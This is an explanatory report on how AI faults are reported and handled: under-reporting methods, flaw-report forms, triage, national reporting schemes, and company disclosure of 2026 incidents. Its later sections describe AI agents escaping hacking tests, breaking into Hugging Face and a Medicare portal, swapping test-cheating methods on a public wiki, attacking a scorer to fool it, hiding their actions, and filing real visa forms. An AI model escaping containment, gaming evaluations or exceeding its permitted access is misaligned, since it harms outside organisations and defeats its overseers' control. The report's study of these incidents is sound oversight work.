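Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two by using repeat reports of the same problem. The first report shows that the problem exists. Further reports, before the city inspects or repairs it, show how quickly people there report a problem they can see. In the simplest version:

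reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time between first reports and inspections

If people in one district make 20 further reports over a combined 100 days, the rate is 0.2 a day, and a new problem gets its first report after five days on average. The rate excludes first reports because the city only knows about problems that have at least one.

The researchers applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago. Even for similar problems, some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. If each problem lasts ten days and people report it at an average rate of 0.2 times a day, the model implies that 14% of problems go unreported. At a third of that rate, 51% go unreported.

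An AI company could apply the same method to faults that last until an update fixes them, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The basic version assumes that people report independently and at a steady rate, so it fails if the first complaint goes viral and prompts the rest. Staff also have to recognise when two reports describe the same fault. Fixing every fault after one report is good for users, but it leaves no repeat reports to count.

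Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, use reports from neighbouring areas to estimate which areas with no reports have a problem. If every surrounding area reports a flood, an area with no reports has probably flooded too. They tested this on New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021, using reports from roughly the first four hours, when only 177 of 2,221 areas had reported a flood. Their model predicted where later reports would come from better than the simpler methods they tested. Inspections assigned using the model were also distributed to poorer and non-white areas more in proportion to their population.

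For AI, the "neighbours" could be clinics with the same software version and similar patients. Suppose reports from these clinics suggest an 80% chance that another clinic has the fault, and that a clinic with the fault reports it 30% of the time. If that other clinic reports nothing, the chance falls only to 74% (0.8 × 0.7 ÷ (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2)). A starting chance of 5% would fall to about 4%.

This method assumes that neighbours are alike. If one clinic's microphones were faulty, the problem wouldn't spread to the others, but the model might wrongly indicate that it had. Agostini and colleagues also assume that nobody sends a false report, which is more reasonable for reports of flooded streets than for complaints about a chatbot.

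### Publicity and organised false reports

News coverage encourages people to report, which helps to find real cases but makes reports from before and after a story hard to compare. According to *Vaccine adverse event reporting system (VAERS)*, which covers 31 years of reports, COVID-19 greatly affected the pattern of reporting, and earlier pandemics had smaller effects. Vaccination campaigns during pandemics also give more people something to report, so publicity can't account for the whole rise in reports.

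If a news story makes everyone twice as likely to report, each group's share of reports stays the same and the β test still works. But a story about one group can make the test misleading. Suppose a group with 20% of users suffers no more harm than anyone else, but a newspaper story about the group makes its members twice as likely to report. The group will then file 33% of reports, and its ratio will be 1.67. Asking people when the problem happened and when they first heard that others had it would help analysts spot this.

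Another approach is to compare the share of reports that mention a particular problem. If 12 of 60 reports about version 3.2 mention a missing dose (20%), compared with 10 of 200 about older versions (5%), the problem is four times as common among reports about the new version. Drug and vaccine researchers call this disproportionality analysis. It doesn't require the number of users, and it isn't affected by publicity that increases every kind of complaint by the same proportion, though publicity about missing doses would still distort it. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* counted a signal only if four versions of the method agreed, and still warns that VAERS data can't show how common a side effect is or what caused it.

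Some people also report things they know are untrue. The encyclopedia article *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* describes an anaesthetist, Jim Laidler, who reported that a vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. It also describes personal-injury lawyers who generated VAERS reports themselves, which could then seem to be independent support for their claims.

A small campaign could create a false pattern in an AI reporting scheme. Suppose there are 200 genuine reports, of which 40 come from a group with 20% of users, so the ratio of its share of reports to its share of users is 1. If somebody adds 50 false reports from invented members of the group, the group then has 90 of 250 reports, and its ratio rises to 1.8. If a chatbot can write each report for 50 cents, as in the earlier bounty example, the campaign costs $25.

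False reports can also hide a real pattern. If the group had filed 70 of the 200 genuine reports, 150 false ones from outside the group would lower its share from 35% to 20%. A company that wanted to avoid an investigation, or a contractor trying to please it, could do this for $75.

The sequential test doesn't protect against false reports, because it only tests whether a group is over-represented. Checking a random sample of reports is more useful. In the first example, if staff checked 30 of the group's 90 reports, they would expect to trace only about 13 to a real consultation. They would then estimate that about 39 of the 90 were genuine, close to the true figure of 40. Staff would also have to check reports from other users, or they would miss a campaign like the one in the second example.

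The clinic could make such checks possible without asking for names by printing a one-time code on each visit summary. A valid code would show that a consultation had taken place and stop anyone from reporting it more than once. The patient could use it without an account with the toolmaker. The code wouldn't stop real patients or doctors from exaggerating together, as customers sometimes do when they flood a product with bad reviews. Someone would have to look at the drafts to find out whether their complaints were true.

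## Joining reports to monitoring data

The toolmaker can check a complaint only if someone can match the report to the draft it describes. Suppose the doctor notices the missing hydrocortisone at 10.20 on a Tuesday, types in the afternoon dose and presses the report button. She knows what the note should have contained. The toolmaker's logs contain the software version, the settings and the transcript, along with records of thousands of other consultations where the same error may have occurred.

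### What goes in the report

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. According to Longpre and Appel, it covers the system, the times, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policies it violates, and tags for setting priorities. For faulty outputs, they also recommend stating how often the fault occurs. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues built a successor, FLARE-AI, an open-source website that produces reports for several recipients at once. The table combines the main fields of both.

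| Field | The doctor's report | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Her name or a pseudonym | Asking questions and sending a reply |
| System and version | Version 3.2, opened inside the clinic's records software | Testing the same product she used |
| Time | Tuesday, 10.20 | Linking the fault to a log entry and to recent updates |
| Session identifier | A code for this consultation | Finding the log without sending its contents |
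| Description | Second hydrocortisone dose missing | Explaining an error that the log alone may not reveal |
| Type of flaw and impact | Omission; possible harm to health | Choosing the right team and the urgency |
| People affected | Patients on split doses | Deciding whom to warn |
| Policy violated | The toolmaker's promise to record every prescription | Separating a flaw from a matter of taste |
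| Evidence | The faulty draft and her correction | Checking the claim |
| Steps to reproduce | Blank | Recreating the fault |
| How often it happens | Blank | Telling a rare slip from a common one |
| Public disclosure | Not posted anywhere | Judging how soon others will know |

FLARE-AI requires six of these fields: the reporter, system, type of flaw, description, impact and time. The existing forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields in total. Reporters wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive reports wanted long ones. In a clinic, the tool can fill in the version, time and session code. The toolmaker's engineers should fill in the two blanks.

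Consent is harder to automate because the transcript contains the patient's words, and he isn't at the screen to approve sending them. Before recording anyone, the clinic therefore has to agree with patients on who may read the transcript after an error. The tool could then send only the lines about medicines and show the doctor what it is sending, since a doctor who has to black out personal details by hand may well give up on reporting.

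The evidence can also disappear. If the toolmaker deletes transcripts after 30 days and the report waits in a queue for 31, the session code no longer matches any transcript. Filing a report should therefore suspend deletion of the reported session's transcript.

### From triage to a confirmed flaw

Someone who understands medicines needs to read the report the same day. A pharmacist would see that missing steroid doses can be dangerous and would ask the clinic to check the patient's record at once, whereas a support agent might reply, reasonably, that doctors must check every draft before signing, and then close the case. The pharmacist shouldn't wait for more complaints before assessing the worst plausible harm.

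Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a system, and suggested matching reports by meaning rather than exact wording. Staff can merge duplicates into one case, but they should record how many different people sent them.

An engineer then uses the session code to find the log entry. The entry won't identify the model version involved if it records only "latest version", or if the toolmaker rents its model and the owner changed it without notice. A toolmaker that rents its model needs a contract that requires the owner to identify each version and give notice of changes.

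Exact versions and dates also help separate overlapping faults. Anthropic explained that the three changes behind Claude Code's decline looked like one problem because each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Sorting complaints by version and how long each session had been idle might have exposed the memory bug sooner.

Next, the engineer tries to reproduce the fault by rerunning the same transcript. One good result proves little, because the fault may be intermittent. If the tool drops the dose in 5% of runs, ten runs will miss the fault 60% of the time (0.95^10 = 0.60), and the engineer needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. She also needs to test the version that customers use, which many of Anthropic's own staff were not using. A "could not reproduce" verdict is therefore of little use without the version and the number of runs.

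### Finding the patients who never reported

Suppose the dose goes missing in 62 of 100 runs. Because of the doctor's report, the toolmaker now knows what to look for. It searches last month's 200,000 consultations for cases where the transcript mentions two doses of one drug but the note lists only one, and finds 900. A pharmacist reads a random 100 of these notes and finds the fault in 70, so about 630 patients may have an incomplete record.

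Only the clinics can ring those patients. If privacy rules prevent the toolmaker from reading the notes, the clinics may also have to run the search and send back only the totals. The toolmaker also has an incentive not to search, because it can handle one complaint as a support ticket but may have to explain 630 known errors to its customers and perhaps a regulator. Clinics should therefore make this search a condition of the contract.

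While engineers work on a repair, the toolmaker can turn off the medication section. The permanent fix might be an instruction to list every dose separately, but one added line can cause a new fault even after weeks of clean tests, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short did. The toolmaker should test the fix on known faulty notes and on several thousand ordinary ones, then release it to a few clinics before the rest. If the fault is in a rented model, only the model's owner can fully repair it.

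Engineers can also use the doctor's report to build a permanent automated check that compares the doses in the transcript with those in the note and warns the doctor before she signs. They should test it on faulty notes they didn't use to write it. Otherwise, it may work only for hydrocortisone. Somebody also has to be responsible for the check after the fault is fixed, or a colleague who is tired of false alarms may switch it off before the fault returns.

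The reply to the doctor is the easiest step to forget, because the case has moved from support to engineering and nobody there knows her. Whoever handled triage should keep the case open until she has an answer. Two sentences could be enough to tell her that version 3.3 fixes the missing doses and that she should recheck split prescriptions in notes signed since 1 September. The clinic can then tell the patient.

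### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed after their faults

After its faults in 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating feedback without exposing private conversations. When complaints returned in 2026, the company could immediately rule out the systems that run its models. The new faults were in the product around the model. Ruling out those systems so quickly is consistent with the continuous tests being in place, but doesn't prove that they were.

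Anthropic then promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. By the time it published its write-up in April 2026, it had built tools for reviewing prompt changes and opened a social media account to explain product decisions.

It had also tried an improved automated check, in which staff gave its code-review tool the faulty change that had caused Claude's forgetfulness, along with all the related code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is a good use of a confirmed fault, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many unknown bugs the tool would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

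After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that problems such as sycophancy could block a launch, that it would give more weight to testers' impressions, and that it would announce even subtle updates. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results from a sycophancy test, the kind of test OpenAI lacked in April. GPT-5 did much better on it than GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether OpenAI would have blocked the launch over a bad score.

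Most of these promises concern internal routines, which customers can't observe. An outside assessor could check them with fairly little work by picking 20 recent changes at random and asking for each one's test results and approval date.

### When several companies have the same flaw

If two rival note-taking tools use the same model, both could leave out the dose. Appel told Stanford HAI that separate models can also share a flaw when developers train them on similar data or give them similar architectures.

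*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A doctor won't spend that long on a report, and she probably doesn't know which model her tool uses.

Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center to take over this work. It would receive one report, work out who is affected and send it to them. Recipients could include model developers, companies that host models, app makers, suppliers of training data and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would set a period for repairs before publication and handle requests for extensions. Stanford HAI says the center would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them.

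The delay makes sense for an attack that criminals could copy, but much less for a missing dose, because nobody can exploit that information and every doctor who hears about it can start checking. A center would need separate rules for the two cases and a way to warn clinics within hours.

Working out who is affected may be the hardest part. Companies often build general-purpose models into products without telling the public, so there is no complete list of the tools that depend on a given model. The model's owner knows its direct customers, so the center would need the owner's help to reach them.

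FLARE-AI already does some of this. It suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw, and produces a file that their software can read. When it launched in July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It doesn't store reports centrally, which gives attackers less to steal but also means that it can't detect when 50 people describe the same fault. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs.

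Leading developers also share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An ordinary fault in a clinic falls outside those categories. The slides also advise against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. Companies that fear triggering such a duty may share less with one another, so a law that requires reports should make clear whether telling a competitor about a flaw triggers that duty.

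### Using monitoring to ask for reports

Monitoring data can also be used to prompt reports from the people who know what happened. When a doctor adds a second dose to a draft, the tool could display a question about whether the original had left it out. She can answer with one click while she still remembers the consultation clearly. The question should appear only after corrections to medicines, and perhaps once a day at most, or doctors will learn to dismiss it.

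Staff have to label these answers as prompted. Otherwise, reports will jump on the day a new pop-up appears, and staff may mistake the jump for a sign of a new fault.

To understand some patterns, the toolmaker needs to talk to users. If clustering shows that doctors at three clinics keep deleting the same paragraph, the toolmaker could call ten of them and ask why. It should also call a few doctors whose drafts raised no alert, since they may have stopped correcting the notes or stopped using the tool, which looks much like satisfaction in the logs.

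Logs can also reveal who suffers from a fault without reporting it. Suppose the toolmaker compares corrections to medicines with the reports that doctors chose to send:

| Consultations | Medication corrections | Reports | Reports per 100 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an interpreter | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| With an interpreter | 300 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 700 | 46 | 6.6 |

Patients who need an interpreter account for 43% of the corrections in the logs, but few of the reports involve them. Doctors may have less time to report the fault after these longer appointments.

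The same figures help an investigator choose b, the limit on over-reporting that the β test has to assume. Here, doctors working without an interpreter send about 1.5 times as many reports per correction as average (10 ÷ 6.6). That ratio is only a starting point for b, because corrections are not the same as errors. If doctors overlook more mistakes in interpreted consultations, the logs will understate the harm too, and somebody will have to compare recordings with notes or ask the patients.

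### Who would run a system for a whole country

One toolmaker's process doesn't help patients whose clinic uses another product. Two American proposals would collect reports across all sectors. In one, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argues for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. CSET draws on evidence from other industries, such as healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The other proposal, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), is by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, who examined 11 existing reporting systems for medicines, transport, cybersecurity and AI.

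| | CSET | Gailmard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Organisations that regulations name, for certain incidents | Main AI developers, at first only for narrowly defined, severe events |
| Who may report | Individuals and groups, plus the public, journalists and watchdogs through an easy route of their own | Businesses that build on AI models, and their users |
| Who receives reports | An independent outside body, under one set of minimum standards | Existing agencies where possible, with reports passed between them |
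| Who investigates | A new, independent agency for significant incidents | Existing agencies, with help from universities |
| Use of other data | Possible automatic collection of technical details | Usage figures, to show how common a problem is |

Gailmard and colleagues want a narrow duty because a broad one could overwhelm agencies with trivial reports. They would review it regularly and widen it if necessary. They acknowledge that starting narrow leaves out existing problems such as bias. The missing dose would probably also fall outside the duty, so under either proposal the doctor's report would most likely be voluntary.

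The proposals would treat that report differently. Gailmard and colleagues would send failures in medical devices to the FDA, which already has the staff and the power to order recalls. But software that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device, and a general chatbot like the one Jim used has no obvious regulator. For such cases, Gailmard and colleagues suggest a central AI office or a team from several agencies. CSET's independent body would accept the report whatever the product, but it would have to develop medical expertise or get it from elsewhere.

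CSET's automatic collection could save the doctor work, since the tool could attach the version and settings to a national report as it does to the toolmaker's. It shouldn't attach the transcript unless the patient has agreed to that too.

The only official cost estimate is for something much smaller. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the bill would require three extra NIST employees and cost $3 million over about five years. The money would have paid for definitions, guidance and a plan for voluntary reporting, but not for anyone to handle the reports.

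By a rough calculation, handling reports might cost almost $9 million a year before software. NASA's aviation system receives about 120,000 reports a year. If an AI reporting system received as many and staff spent half an hour on each, it would need about 35 people, each costing $250,000 a year by the Budget Office's figure. The US AI Safety Institute's entire budget for 2024 was $10 million, according to Gailmard and colleagues. If CSET's investigation agency took on 20 cases a year, with five people working six months on each, it would add about $12.5 million a year.

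Using existing agencies should cost less at first because they already have forms, databases and lawyers. The saving will shrink if five agencies each have to hire their own AI specialists. The best place to start seems to be a single public form that passes reports to existing agencies. An investigation agency could follow if serious cases keep falling outside every agency's remit. Stein and colleagues also favour working in stages, since it is hard to know in advance what will work. Governments could begin by collecting public accounts of harm, then consider an ombudsman for citizens and compulsory reports of major incidents.

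Congress is considering a more modest plan. Three members introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) in June. A revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST set up voluntary reporting and a national database of flaws, which a university or research institution could maintain. It defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues. For incidents, it calls only for groundwork, including a study of whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NIST is not a regulator, so it couldn't make the toolmaker fix anything.

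Like the whistleblower bill, this one will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### What a team could measure

A toolmaker doesn't need a new law to check whether its own process works. One useful measure is the time from the first report of a fault to its confirmation. This should include the time before staff recognised the report's importance. Measuring from when an engineer opens a case would leave out the weeks in which nobody believed the complaint.

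Measures of how quickly a team confirms reports have to account for open cases too. Suppose a team confirmed six of ten credible reports within three days and has left the other four open for two months. The median time for the closed cases is three days or less, which looks excellent. Publishing the number and age of open cases alongside the median would reveal the other four.

Another measure is the share of confirmed faults that each channel found first. The table gives invented figures for a year.

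| Who or what gave the first sign | Confirmed faults | Serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | 24 | 3 |
| Users | 10 | 4 |
| Patients and relatives | 1 | 1 |
| Clinics and researchers | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

Monitoring found 60% of the faults but only 30% of the serious ones. A manager who saw only the first figure might cut the staff who read reports. Monitoring's share can also mislead over time, because it will rise if doctors stop sending reports, so the team should track the number of faults each channel finds as well as the percentages. It should also record whether a second channel found the same fault independently, since capture–recapture estimates depend on that overlap.

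Automatic thank-you messages can easily inflate the share of people who get an answer to their report. A reply should count only if it tells the person what staff found, even if they found nothing wrong. For an anonymous report, the team can count an answer left in a secure inbox. The team should also break the figure down by who sent the report, because a company could answer 90% of doctors and almost no patients and still report a high overall rate.

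Staff who have to meet such targets may close difficult cases too quickly. A reviewer from outside the team could reopen 50 of the year's 500 rejected reports, chosen at random. If three describe real faults, about 30 of the 500 probably do, and the team has already told the people who sent them that nothing was wrong.

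## When companies report on themselves

The toolmaker in that example would not discover its 30 or so wrongly rejected reports unless it let an outsider look, and it could then choose whether to tell its customers. Companies that build the most powerful AI models are in a similar position when one of their systems does something dangerous. The developer holds the logs and decides whether the event is serious enough to report. It is also the one that loses customers, faces lawsuits and is sometimes fined when it discloses an event.

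Suppose that admitting a failure would cost a company $20 million, while getting caught hiding it would cost $60 million. Hiding it then costs less on average unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three (20 ÷ 60). That chance may be high if a model breaks into another company, because that company could notice, but it is close to zero if the event stays inside the developer's laboratory. An extra $1 million fine for hiding the failure, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation, would lower the threshold only from 33.3% to 32.8%. An extra fine of $300 million, which is 3% of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, would lower it to 5.6%.

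Companies also have reasons to be open that this calculation leaves out. For example, some staff want other developers to learn from a failure. In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside systems without permission, and these incidents show what some companies did in practice.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

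| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads staff to a serious compromise of an internal service, which they take offline |
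| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert reveals unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

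OpenAI's software had raised two alerts before the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of agents talking to one another. As with the Tumbler Ridge killer's ChatGPT account, part of the failure was in how people responded after detection. Monitoring also failed during the attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that no system warned the researchers running the test what their agents were doing. OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

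Hugging Face had detected the intruder and begun containing it before OpenAI made the connection. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about an event that nobody else could discover.

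OpenAI still deserves credit for telling Hugging Face on the day it found the link and telling the public a day later, even though no American law clearly required it to. Its August report is 37 pages long and includes signals that OpenAI itself missed.

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to the later report, the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days earlier. Someone who read only the first announcement could easily have thought that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

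Outside investigators also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, read the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed their main motive.

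### Medicare, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI was much slower to tell Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the event by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

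On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. The email offered a briefing and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Staff saw it the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived, so the Australian government was responsible for part of the delay. But OpenAI had known for at least 29 days before it sent the email, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the break-in on its own.

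OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

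Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, as Fischer and Presta recount.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged the behaviour misaligned and found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that other developers quickly identified similar incidents after that announcement, so OpenAI's openness may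 have led them to search their records. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two stranger cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them. Another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

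| Case | Event | Company knew | Affected organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Philadelphia case, the police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report what its model had done. Most of the delay came before the company knew about it, so a promise to disclose quickly would have made little difference without better monitoring.

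### What the law requires

Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. Some general rules may apply. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a company as large as Google's parent could break into three small firms without a material effect on its own finances, and most of the reported AI attacks did not expose personal data.

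The laws written for AI set these deadlines:

| Law | In effect | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Now | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Now; the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |

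The duty to report "without undue delay", as Fischer and Presta describe it, sets no number of days, so a developer could argue about when a report is due. But in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) gives EU limits of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents.

If SB 53 had covered the Medicare event, OpenAI's 15-day deadline for reporting it would have passed on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI sent the email. A 72-hour deadline would have passed by 15 August. OpenAI could have met either deadline in the Hugging Face case.

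A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare event because it searched old records, and that discovery would have started the deadline period. A competitor that never searched would have broken no deadline. A law could reduce this problem by requiring regular searches.

### Why most of these events did not clearly count

SB 53's four kinds of "critical safety incident" mostly require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack most closely fits the kind that concerns deception, because the agents tried to disguise what they had done. But that provision has an exception for tests, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy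 brief. The New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the threshold.

A proposed federal law has a similar gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they escaped. Lawmakers probably wanted to let companies provoke bad behaviour in tests without reporting it each time, which is sensible, but the exception should end when a model escapes the test environment.

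Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers the Hugging Face attack. A serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably excludes the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

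OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the company did not file a formal report on another event, the "RubyGems" incident. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Because the definition is so uncertain, it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the law by not filing, and the company had to make the first judgement about its own conduct.

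### What regulators have done so far

In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a spokesperson in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some coverage, including Fischer and Presta's, describes this as an investigation. People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could open in December or January. These could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

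The companies would have a serious defence, since the AI Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers events during internal tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their research properly. If that argument fails, a developer could have a legal duty when selling a model but not when testing it, even if the model did the same damage to an outside company.

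The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government. That process was still in development when Hoefer described it in early November. No federal law clearly requires companies to disclose incidents, so it isn't obvious what would happen to one that didn't.

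NIST and two US security agencies published more detailed guidance in the same month. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed. This definition fits the 2026 cases much better than SB 53's does. For example, it could cover a model that submits a real visa form when told to practise on a copy. But the guidance is voluntary, so companies don't have to use the definition.

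Australia intends to go further. In November it announced plans for a new AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Legislation should follow in 2027.

### When outsiders can check the company's account

Hugging Face could check OpenAI's account because it had its own records. It published a post-mortem on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's report. Forlini found the post-mortem more technical than OpenAI's report, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report did not include the instructions its researchers had given the agents. If the companies had disagreed about what the agents took, a third party could have compared the two sets of logs.

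In another case, outsiders revealed the event without the developer's help. OpenAI agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki to swap ways of cheating on tests. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Because the wiki's edit history is public, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, was later able to count more than 15,000 edits by the agents. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

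About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose a username. The edits also stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses had looked at the site, which is stronger evidence. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. It described the episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and said that the industry has no standard for reporting such events. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

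This kind of check fails when the affected organisation doesn't realise that an AI system caused the problem. A visa officer who receives an incomplete application has no reason to suspect an AI model that escaped from a test, and a false homicide tip looks much like a human hoax. The patient who blames his doctor for the missing tablet likewise can't see the system responsible.

If an event stays inside the laboratory, there may be no outside witness. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure in July, and almost everything the public knows about that event comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement excluded the later part of it. An employee could contradict the company's account, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters, but she would have to know about the event and risk speaking.

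### Reporting near misses and keeping the records

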